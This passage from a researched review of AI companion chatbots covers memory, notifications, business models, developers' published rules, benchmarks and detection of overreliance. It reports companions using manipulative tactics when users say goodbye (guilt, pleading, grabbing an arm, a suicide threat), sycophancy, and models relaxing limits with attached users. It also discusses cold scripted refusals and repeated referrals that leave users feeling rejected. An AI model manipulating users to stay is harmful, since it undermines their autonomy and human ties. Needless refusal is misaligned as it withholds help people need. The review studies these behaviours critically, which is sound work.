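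The figures also don't show that coaches disrupt lives, since people whose work or relationships are already suffering have more reason to want a coach, and posts about coaching are more likely to mention goals and setbacks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic companions, but a rule limited to romance would still miss the roles in which users in their data most often described disruption.

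### Memory and unprompted messages

Lasting memory of a particular user is essential to a companion but optional for a tool, according to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). It saves people from explaining their lives again in every conversation, and it can feel like affection. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she felt her companion genuinely cared about her when it brought up a small detail from much earlier.

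Memory can also make flattery more persuasive, because the chatbot can tailor it to what the user has confided. It makes leaving harder too, since a user who switches to another app loses the shared history. Some operators charge users for access to that history. Rauh and colleagues found that Paradot told users it was creating memories, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to view those memories. Nobody has run a long trial of the same companion with and without memory, so these risks are plausible but have not been measured.

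Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Both Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for switching notifications on. Some unprompted messages may be welcome, such as reminders to take medication.

These messages can also arrive when the user is with other people. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her human boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". Another participant recognised that the messages might be the platform nudging her to chat, but still thought her companion might be afraid of being ignored. So understanding the commercial motive behind the messages may not be enough to stop them from influencing someone. Operators could easily measure the effect of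 notifications by turning them off for a random half of consenting users and asking both groups about their sleep and time with friends.

### Constant availability

Constant availability is hard to judge because it creates both a benefit and a risk. Someone who panics at three in the morning can get an answer without waking anybody. But a chatbot keeps responding to a complaint long after a friend would have tired of it, so the user has to decide when to stop.

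Many companions make conversations harder to end by closing each reply with a question. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which would have been a natural place to stop, but it asked him to say more about how he was feeling. When another participant said she wanted to go out and talk to people instead, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, but added, "until then, you always have me". Replika, Linky and Paradot also rewarded users with in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day.

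The relationship as a whole has no natural end either. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion once the user was no longer around to talk to it. They point out that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved away. A companion could have a happy ending like this, but users might object strongly if an operator imposed one.

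### Resistance to saying goodbye

The best evidence on any single feature concerns how companions reply when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers checked each reply for manipulation.

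PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, the well-being companion Flourish, did not do this, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave either a manipulative reply based on the audit or a neutral one, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

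| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a calm day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
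| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Hinting at an untold secret worked by making people curious. Anger also led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept typing. In about 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. When the chatbot tried to restrain one person, they offered to come back after eight that evening. Guilt didn't explain the effect either, but participants had used the chatbot for only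 15 minutes, so we can't tell from this experiment how guilt affects someone who has talked to a companion for a year.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that hinting at a secret delayed users equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 43 for the hint of a secret, 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for emotional neglect and 74 for restraint. Clingy replies may therefore make customers more likely to quit the app than the hint of a secret does, even though the hint delays them most.

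Such replies delayed people in the experiments, but the longest average delay was little more than a minute and a half. Some of the effect may not come from manipulation, because most of the manipulative replies invited an answer, while the neutral reply closed the conversation. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might have kept people talking too. Farewells appeared in only 11.5% of Flourish conversations and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the five manipulative apps have similar farewell rates, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. People say goodbye more often in long conversations, though, so heavy users probably meet these replies more often.

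The audit also can't show who is responsible for the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create the characters on Character.AI. A possessive reply could therefore come from a user's script, the model's training or the operator's instructions.

Companions can also resist when someone wants to leave for good. Rauh and colleagues told each of the five apps they studied that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character begged them not to go, and Linky's asked why they would do that. HiWaifu's character was slightly guilt-inducing but ended by walking away. In the worst case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a character threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book. The woman knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened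 her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

### Is the business model to blame?

Some critics blame how companies make money from companionship, rather than companionship itself. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. An operator that earns more when people stay longer, buy gifts or keep subscribing has a reason to make its companion act needy. On this view, the same technology could be mostly harmless if run by an organisation with different incentives.

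A lot of evidence supports this argument. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sold in-app currency, and Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that blocked her during arguments. She quickly used up her free daily messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more. Flourish, which never used manipulation when users said goodbye, sold no premium add-ons at the time and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose.

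But Flourish is only one app, and it was also the only one designed for well-being. Among the other five, the rate of manipulative goodbyes doesn't neatly match the source of revenue. Chai carried advertising, which brings in more money the longer users stay, yet it had the lowest rate. Replika carried no advertising and had more than twice Chai's rate. An operator that charges a flat monthly fee gains little from an extra hour of chat, since it has to pay for the computing power, but it still loses money when a user cancels.

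The best reply to the critics is that a warm, honest product with no engagement target could still cause overreliance. Suppose a charity runs a free companion that never claims to have feelings, never sends the first message and never tries to prolong a conversation. A widower talks to it every evening because it is patient, remembers his wife's name and is easier than joining a walking group. After a year he has stopped seeing anyone. Nobody has manipulated him or made money from him, but he may be worse off than if he had joined the group.

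Some evidence supports this reply. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, warmer models produced more attachment even though the government researchers running it had nothing to sell. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose assistants turn to them for social and emotional support within days, often without meaning to, and that unhealthy attachments can develop gradually. Five of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had dated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, none of which is sold mainly as a companion. The GPT-4o update became sycophantic because it was trained on approval, a method a charity might also use to make its chatbot more helpful.

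The business model probably explains the paywalls, the daily rewards and some of the pleading. That is a good reason to remove them, but an operator that does so still needs to check whether its users are becoming isolated.

### What to keep and what to turn off

In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues asked 13 researchers at a 2025 workshop of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence to list features that encourage emotional reliance and sort them into "keep", "not sure" and "turn off". Participants kept cheaper computing and larger context windows, which let a model take in more of a conversation at once. They marked only a few features to turn off, notably sycophancy and human-like presentation, and some thought users should be free to choose even those. They were unsure about many features, including maximising engagement, which they thought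 could be deliberate or a by-product of making a model helpful and coherent.

These are the opinions of a small group, but the three categories are useful because they don't require a verdict on every feature. The evidence on goodbyes justifies turning off more features than the workshop did.

| Decision | Feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Patience and night-time availability | They help people who have nobody to wake |
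| Keep | Memory that users can inspect and erase | It has clear uses, and its risks are unmeasured |
| Not sure | Romantic roles for adults | Many want them, and the evidence can't separate cause from effect |
| Not sure | Unprompted messages that users have requested | They could be reminders or interruptions |
| Turn off | Sycophancy | It can reinforce bad decisions and mistaken beliefs |
| Turn off | Claimed suffering, hints of secrets and restraint at a goodbye | They delay people who have said they want to leave |
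| Turn off | Rewards for daily visits or for enabling notifications | They encourage use whether or not the user needs company |

A user writing a gothic romance can still have the vampire grab her arm at the door, as long as the companion drops the role when she says she needs to go to bed.

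## Writing rules for how the model should behave

When a user says goodnight to a vampire character who is holding her arm, the model playing the vampire has to tell whether she is really leaving or continuing the story. Someone also has to decide what the model should do when it can't tell. The main developers now publish rules for emotional conversations, but they disagree about how much to leave to the model's judgment.

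### From a general aim to an instruction

An aim such as "support the user's well-being" is too vague to determine how a model should reply to someone who feels lonely. The model could offer to talk, suggest phoning a friend, or say that it longs to hold them, and a developer could call any of these replies supportive.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, has a section called "Respect real-world ties" that says the model should support the user's connection to the wider world. It forbids the model to "proactively escalate emotional closeness" through undue familiarity or unprompted flirting, which an evaluator can check for in a reply. This rule is at the root level, the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override it. A company may give its companion a name and a manner, but it may not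 instruct the companion to talk users out of seeing their friends.

Finally, OpenAI pairs good replies with bad ones. In the example of the lonely user, the model offers to talk and asks what would help most in the good reply, while in the bad one it says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. Such pairs are useful because no definition of "undue" could cover every conversation.

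*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, relies more on judgement. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but notes that they can fail in situations nobody foresaw. One example is a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. A model required to follow it even when this didn't serve the user might generalise that it "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person", and carry that trait into other conversations.

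Askell and Carlsmith still favour firm rules where errors are severe or where flexibility would invite manipulation. By that standard, a firm rule should bar the model from claiming to suffer when a user leaves, because the claim is easy to recognise and nobody needs to hear it. Deciding whether to mention a user's brother in a particular conversation, however, requires judgement.

### What the published rules cover

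Google describes its approach in less detail. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write that Google has trained Gemini not to reinforce any user's false beliefs or validate urges to self-harm. They list limits on Gemini acting like a companion only under protections for minors.

ElliQ, a robot for older people who live alone, has unusually well-documented principles for a product sold as a companion. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analysed internal documents from ElliQ's development team. The team wanted the robot to support the user's goals and relationships, avoid overdependence and present itself authentically.

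| Rules | Operative words or principle | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all users | No relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" | When closeness starts to undermine other ties |
| Askell and Carlsmith, for Claude | Reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection" | What this particular person would endorse |
| Jones Bell and Richardson, for minors using Gemini | Avoid language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs" | Where kindness becomes simulated intimacy |
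| Berlinger et al., on ElliQ | Prevent overdependence on the robot | How much dependence is too much |

The rule for Claude relies on the user's reflective judgement, but a long relationship with a chatbot can shape how the user judges that relationship. Askell and Carlsmith partly address this by treating reliance differently when the user has said they want to improve their own abilities, or when the model can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the user's interest. OpenAI's rule doesn't depend on the user's approval, but to apply it the model would need to know what the user's human relationships were like before the chatbot, and it often won't know that.

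### Accepting a relationship role honestly

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to be their friend or girlfriend. The argument for refusing is that the role encourages people to treat software as a person. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that conversational AI should mainly be a tool that supports human systems, and that rewarding warm-sounding replies in training weakens the boundary between tool and companion. A rule to refuse is also easy to write and test.

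But many users know they are talking to an AI, and refusing the role takes away something they chose. Refusing may not prevent attachment either, since people also become attached to general-purpose assistants that have never accepted a role. A better rule lets the model accept the role from an adult but limits what it does in it. The model can play a girlfriend in a story as long as it admits to being an AI when the user seems unsure, never pleads with them to stay, and doesn't compete with the people in their life. It also shouldn't propose the role, as the chatbot did when it thanked "my human partner" at the end of an essay.

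OpenAI gives an example in which a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that's okay. The approved reply is kind but doesn't claim to return the feelings. It says that feeling close is natural, and that the feelings are fine if they don't harm the user's relationships or lead the user to withdraw from what matters. The rejected reply claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about other people.

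"Do you love me?" is harder, because the answer the user hopes for may be false. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to tell even white lies, such as pretending to love a gift. Their rule covers only sincere assertions, so a character in a story the user set up could still say yes. The model has to judge whether the question is part of the story. If the user has just asked whether she should leave her husband, the question is probably sincere. When this is unclear, the model should first answer as if the question were sincere, because interrupting a story does less harm than leaving the user with a false belief that she is loved.

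Even developers who want a model to be honest about its feelings may disagree about what the honest answer is. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness, so "I feel nothing at all" would claim more than the company thinks it knows. A model could avoid the dispute by saying, "I'm an AI, and I can't love you the way a person could. I don't spend the day waiting for you. But these conversations clearly matter to you, and we can talk about why."

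Whether adults should be able to opt into romance depends partly on what they give up by doing so. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Social AI Design Code, developed with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code restricts flattery, claims of emotion and invented personal histories by default, but an informed adult may override each restriction, for example by asking for role-play. OpenAI's ban on "proactive" flirting also seems to allow flirting when an adult asks for it.

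One objection to letting users opt in to romantic companionship is that someone who agrees on the first day can't know how they will feel after six months, and the most eager users may be the loneliest. The operator could handle this by giving rules different levels of authority. Adults could turn on romantic language, but no user could turn off the rules that the model must be honest about being an AI, leave users free to go, and respect their other relationships. Someone could then write a story with a jealous lover and still get an honest answer when they asked for one.

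### When to mention other people or professional help

A rule to "encourage human contact" could lead a chatbot to tell A, the invented 61-year-old, to see friends every night. A has two old friends and would soon find this patronising. If A mentions that one of them is visiting on Saturday, the chatbot can ask on Sunday how it went. That shows interest in the friendship without implying that A should be talking to somebody else.

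It makes sense for the model to encourage human connection more directly when the user describes a change, such as dropping a friend, or says that nobody else understands them. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends. The approved reply says a short break can be okay, warns that cutting everyone off might leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead.

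The model should suggest professional help when a professional could do something it can't, such as diagnosing depression or changing a prescription. It helps to name the specific benefit. "A doctor could check whether your new tablets are keeping you awake" gives the user a reason to go, while "please consult a professional" is too generic to do so. The model should also avoid offering certainty in place of help. At a Data & Society panel, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei pointed out that a chatbot trying to be helpful might promise someone that they are definitely going to be okay, which isn't therapeutic.

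### Stricter rules for minors

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. Under these principles, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive role-play or to help conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. The option of turning to an adult other than a parent matters to a teenager who is unsafe at home.

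The rules became stricter in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ruled out romantic language, anything that encourages a teenager to depend on the chatbot emotionally, and any hint that it is conscious or has feelings. Allison Mishkin of OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that staff had looked for "hypothetical cues that a model could give" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. One result is that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend", according to the company, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

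C, the invented 15-year-old in a romance with a persona, would notice the difference immediately. These rules forbid both the romance and the persona's claim that it will be miserable alone. Google's protections for minors would also rule out that claim, because the persona is expressing a need.

These rules can also hurt users if a model applies them bluntly. A teenager who writes "you're my only friend" may hear "I'm not your friend" as one more rejection. The model could still follow the rule by saying that it's an AI, that having no friends at school sounds hard, and that it would like to hear what lunchtime is like.

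Published protections also don't guarantee a safe product. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both Gemini versions for young people "High Risk", partly because they failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms. Those tests predate Google's 2026 update, so they can't show how the current version performs.

### Three replies to B

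B is the invented 35-year-old whose use of a companion app has risen from 20 minutes a day to three hours. B has told the companion about two failed attempts to cut down. On a Tuesday night, B tells it about skipping football again and blaming a bad knee. The companion asks what B did instead. "Came home and talked to you," B writes. "My brother's rung twice and I let it ring. You're the only one I actually want to talk to. You do care about me, don't you?"

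A cold reply would be "I am an AI language model. I do not have feelings and cannot form relationships. If you are struggling, please contact someone you trust or a mental health professional."

An indulgent reply would be: "Of course I care. I've been waiting for you all day. Your brother only rings to make you feel guilty, and I'd never do that. Stay as long as you like."

To be supportive while setting limits, the model could reply, "I'm an AI, so I can't care about you the way your brother does, and you don't owe me your evenings. It makes sense that talking here feels easier. But you told me you wanted to cut down, and now you've missed football and two of his calls. What makes it hard to pick up? If you don't feel like talking to him, we could write him a short text and then stop for the night."

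The indulgent reply breaks nearly every rule in the table. In it, the model falsely claims to have been waiting and tells B that the brother has bad motives, which it can't know. OpenAI's root rule would forbid this reply even if the app's operator had written a persona that talks this way. The reply also fails the test for Claude, because two attempts to cut down are good evidence that B wouldn't endorse this reliance on reflection. Google's published ban on expressing needs wouldn't apply, since B is an adult. However, Google also says it prioritises human connection for everyone.

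It is harder to show that the cold reply breaks any single rule. It states that it's from an AI, doesn't flatter B and mentions other people. But it doesn't address anything B has just said, including about the brother. The reply would fail Askell and Carlsmith's standard, because they want Claude to avoid needless disclaimers and answers that are unhelpful out of caution. It is also much less warm than OpenAI's examples.

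The supportive reply fits all four sets of rules best because it answers B's question truthfully and uses a goal that B chose. It still involves some risky guesses. B may have a good reason to avoid the brother, so the reply asks before offering to help with a text. B might also dislike being reminded of the failed attempts. Without memory of earlier sessions, the model wouldn't know about those attempts and could respond only to the football and the calls.

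B might answer, "Don't start. I just want to chat." The model should then drop the subject for the night, without punishing B by turning formal. It could talk about the film B watched, but it should not use a cliffhanger to keep B up. If B mentions next week that the brother has stopped ringing, the model has a new reason to raise the subject again. If B mentions wanting to die, the model needs different rules, and the operator may need to do more than reply.

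### When caution feels like rejection

A cold reply can end a conversation in which someone was about to say something important, though developers might think it is the safe choice because it is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience chatbots' refusals, a clinician warned that someone who gets only a hotline number may feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

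*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes treating abrupt refusal as a harm in itself. Users have described scripted refusals as arbitrary and unsettling, and some felt they had to fight with the AI to get empathy. The proposal is mainly conceptual, so it explains how a refusal could make things worse but doesn't show how often that happens.

A referral also has to be to help the user is willing to use. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* was reluctant to call 988, the US crisis line, because it had checked their location on an earlier call. They also feared that calling unnecessarily could bring the police to their door. Repeating the number addresses neither concern. A chatbot might do better to ask why the person is reluctant to call, then suggest a friend, a doctor or a text service.

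In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, one respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent went to sleep without calling. In the study, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to an AI, which the researchers consider a less desirable outcome than seeking help, but also a sign that the immediate danger had eased. This case doesn't show whether a better conversation would have led to a call.

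The clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* still generally supported referrals because they thought language models were too unpredictable to handle a crisis alone. That is a good reason to keep referrals, at least for suicidal users. But users may not act on them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. Most users might well refuse a chatbot's referral, yet the researchers knew of no earlier tests of what chatbots do after a refusal.

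A persistent crisis-line button could reduce the need for repeated referrals. According to Jones Bell and Richardson, once Google's Gemini recognises a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, a one-touch option to chat with, call or text a crisis line stays available for the rest of the conversation. If the option remains on the screen, the model doesn't have to end every message with a referral and can focus on responding to the person. Researchers could test this by comparing the button with repeated written referrals, measuring how many people contact the line and how many keep talking.

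### Do models follow the rules?

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's rulebook already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI has since found that its October 2025 model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies than earlier versions. The reduction alone doesn't show how often the model still fails, since an 80% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 2%, or from 50% to 10%.

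Outside researchers have built several tests. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours and sorts the replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain a boundary or are neutral. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 all gave many more reinforcing replies than boundary-setting ones. These models are now old, and *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) points out that the original test used one AI judge and one sample of each reply. A reinforcing reply also isn't necessarily harmful, since comforting someone may reinforce companionship and still be the right thing to do.

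Huang and colleagues ran a more recent and much larger test of how 26 models replied to 969 opening messages. They based these on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, rewriting some of them. A strong model judged each reply against nine rules from the Social AI Design Code.

| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | Around 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
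| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Huang and colleagues included a check only if at least one of three older models had broken that rule in reply to that message, so these failure rates reflect difficult cases, not ordinary conversations. The test is still useful for comparing models, and the ranking barely changed when models from other companies did the judging.

The improvement was uneven. Across all 26 models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI to users who seemed to treat them as a real person (63% of checks) and presenting themselves as a comfort or a replacement for human connection (also 63%). Even Grok-4.7 failed the disclosure checks 53.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 failed them 16.3 percentage points more often than Opus 4.7, despite doing slightly better overall, so developers need to check each rule again with every release. Letting a model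 reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

A model could also fail this test by following its own developer's rules. The Social AI Design Code forbids a chatbot from presenting itself as able to comfort someone in distress. In OpenAI's approved reply to the lonely user, the model says it's sorry to hear this and offers to talk, which a strict judge might count as a violation. The cold reply to B would probably pass every check. Scores like these measure whether a model avoids certain risks, so an operator that relied on them alone could end up with a chatbot that scores well on safety but doesn't help B.

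*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate real support from a show of warmth in Chinese and English conversations. A good companion has to choose the right times to challenge the user and to leave a problem unsolved for a while. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive, which suggests that an operator can't make a companion more supportive just by making its character more convincing.

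Tests of single replies also miss gradual change. Huang and colleagues ran 16 models through 229 longer conversations, of two to five user messages, in which the problem appeared only after the opening. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the single messages. Part of the increase is because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison closer to B's situation. It tested eight leading models with simulated users who gradually treated the chatbot as more human, grew more attached to it or became more dependent on it, and with matched users who didn't escalate. When users escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than they did with the matched users. A model may therefore be most likely to relax its limits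 with the users who most need it to keep them.

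## Detecting trouble and deciding how to respond

If a model relaxes its limits with users like B, the operator needs some other way to notice that B is in trouble. The app's records contain B's words, the time and length of each session, and the rise in use from 20 minutes to three hours a day over six months. They don't contain the missed football or the brother's calls unless B mentions them.

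Those missing facts often distinguish overreliance from a heavy habit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described near-daily use "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". The operator could have seen the frequent use and perhaps the late hours, but a teenager working night shifts over the holidays might leave a similar record.

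*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how that changes, may indicate dependence better than session length does. A system that compared users with their own past would flag B but not A, the 61-year-old with a steady half-hour habit. But it would also flag someone who was chatting more because of a broken leg, and it might detect nothing if A's two old friends moved away.

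### Looking for overreliance in transcripts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy meant to help annotators mark overreliance in a transcript. It separates how people rely on a chatbot from the harms that result. The 14 behaviours it lists include saying that only the AI understands you, letting it judge whether your feelings are justified, and coming back after trying to stop. The 35 harms include sadness, lost confidence and isolation. Annotators counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot, so they would not count grief that a user merely mentioned.

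The conversations came from adult users of Replika and Character.AI who donated their chat histories. After removing fragments and pure role-play, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five annotators labelled each transcript independently, then reviewed the combined labels and kept those that a majority supported. Their initial agreement was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

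At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The list of behaviours is broad, so the 63% doesn't mean that most of these users were overreliant. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, and the most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues accept that neither is harmful in itself. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

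The harms varied in seriousness. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. Another user felt guilty about not making enough time for her companion. The annotators also counted as harm a woman's bad feelings after a conversation made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, though that realisation may have helped the couple. Because dependence appears in the lists of both reliance and harms, some of the overlap between the two comes from how the lists were drawn up.

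The researchers then tested how well three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect each behaviour. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and set 0.70 as the pass mark. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best combination using the same data they used for scoring.

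No combination detected any cases of the other two behaviours: saying that you no longer need to talk to other people, and returning compulsively. These most resemble B's shrinking social life and failed attempts to cut down. They were also the rarest, with five instances of the first and one of the second, perhaps because people seldom announce them. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend watching for patterns that build up over time, but their data can't test this well because the median chat history covered only about two and a half hours among the 63 people with usable timestamps.

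### Why most alarms can be false

The detectors' task was also easier than it would be in a real product, because one message in five in each test showed the behaviour. Claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable occurred 16 times in 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector catches all 16 and wrongly flags one of 64 other messages, which is roughly how well the best one did in the test. About 94% of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all the other messages, it would raise about 199 false alarms, and only 7% of its alarms would be right. The real figure might be higher, because half of the other messages in the test showed a different behaviour from the list, which made them harder to tell apart.

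The same problem arises when counting people. At a base rate of 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning in a given week, 1,500 of a million users have the condition. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95% of them, or 1,425. With 95% specificity, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 998,500 users, or 49,925 people.

| Detector | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
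|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |
| The same, but it must flag a user twice | 1,354 | 2,496 | 35% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |

The middle row assumes the two alarms are independent, which is optimistic because a crime novelist, for example, who triggers the detector this week will probably trigger it again next week.

The first detector raises 35 false alarms for every right one. That is accurate enough for a gentle question, such as "You've sounded worn out this week. How are things?", because the 35 people who don't need it can easily ignore it. Phoning families would require a more accurate detector, since 35 of every 36 calls would be unnecessary. If 59% of alarms were right, an operator could justify having a trained person read the conversation, but about four in ten would still be wrong, so the operator shouldn't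 call a relative or an ambulance automatically. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response.

Asking a gentle question also produces better evidence. Suppose that 60% of the 1,425 people in real trouble say so when asked, and 2% of the 49,925 others give an answer that sounds just as worrying. The operator would then have 855 correct alarms and about 999 false ones, raising the share that are correct from 3% to 46%.

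The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the product. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real sessions of the therapy app Ash. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found that six, or 1%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If 1% of users had the condition, 16% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 3% in the original example.

It is hard to prove that any detector has 99.9% specificity, because experts don't fully agree on what a crisis is. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), switching to a different set of labels raised the number of crisis messages from 18 to 26 out of 94. AI judges also vary. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that three models mostly agreed on which of 3,000 items involved a crisis, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 flagged 10.7%.

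### Changing the reply

The least intrusive response is for the chatbot to answer differently. If B keeps asking whether the brother is being manipulative, the chatbot could ask what B thinks before giving an opinion, or offer several explanations instead of one verdict. Nguyen and colleagues suggest both. Neither reveals anything to anyone else, and a false alarm does the user very little harm.

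Most of the evidence that this works is about the model's replies. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 model met the company's standards in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. That figure doesn't measure whether users came to rely on the model less.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an outside test that ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026, found both good and bad changes. Clinical reviewers judged much of what the new version wrote in a crisis to be sound. But on prompts that warranted a referral, the share of replies ending with a question, usually a safety check, fell from 28% to 2%. One such prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. It would have been useful to ask where she was. The teen settings may not have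 caused the drop, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds.

A changed reply can also fail because the chatbot gives up too easily. One tester described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, which might have helped it understand the next conversation.

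### Reminders

Break reminders interrupt the user but don't require anyone to read the conversation. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each topic might never get one. An operator could fix this by adding up time across chats. It would then need to find out whether users take the break, which this test couldn't show because the testers were working through prompts and had no personal reason, such as sleep, to stop.

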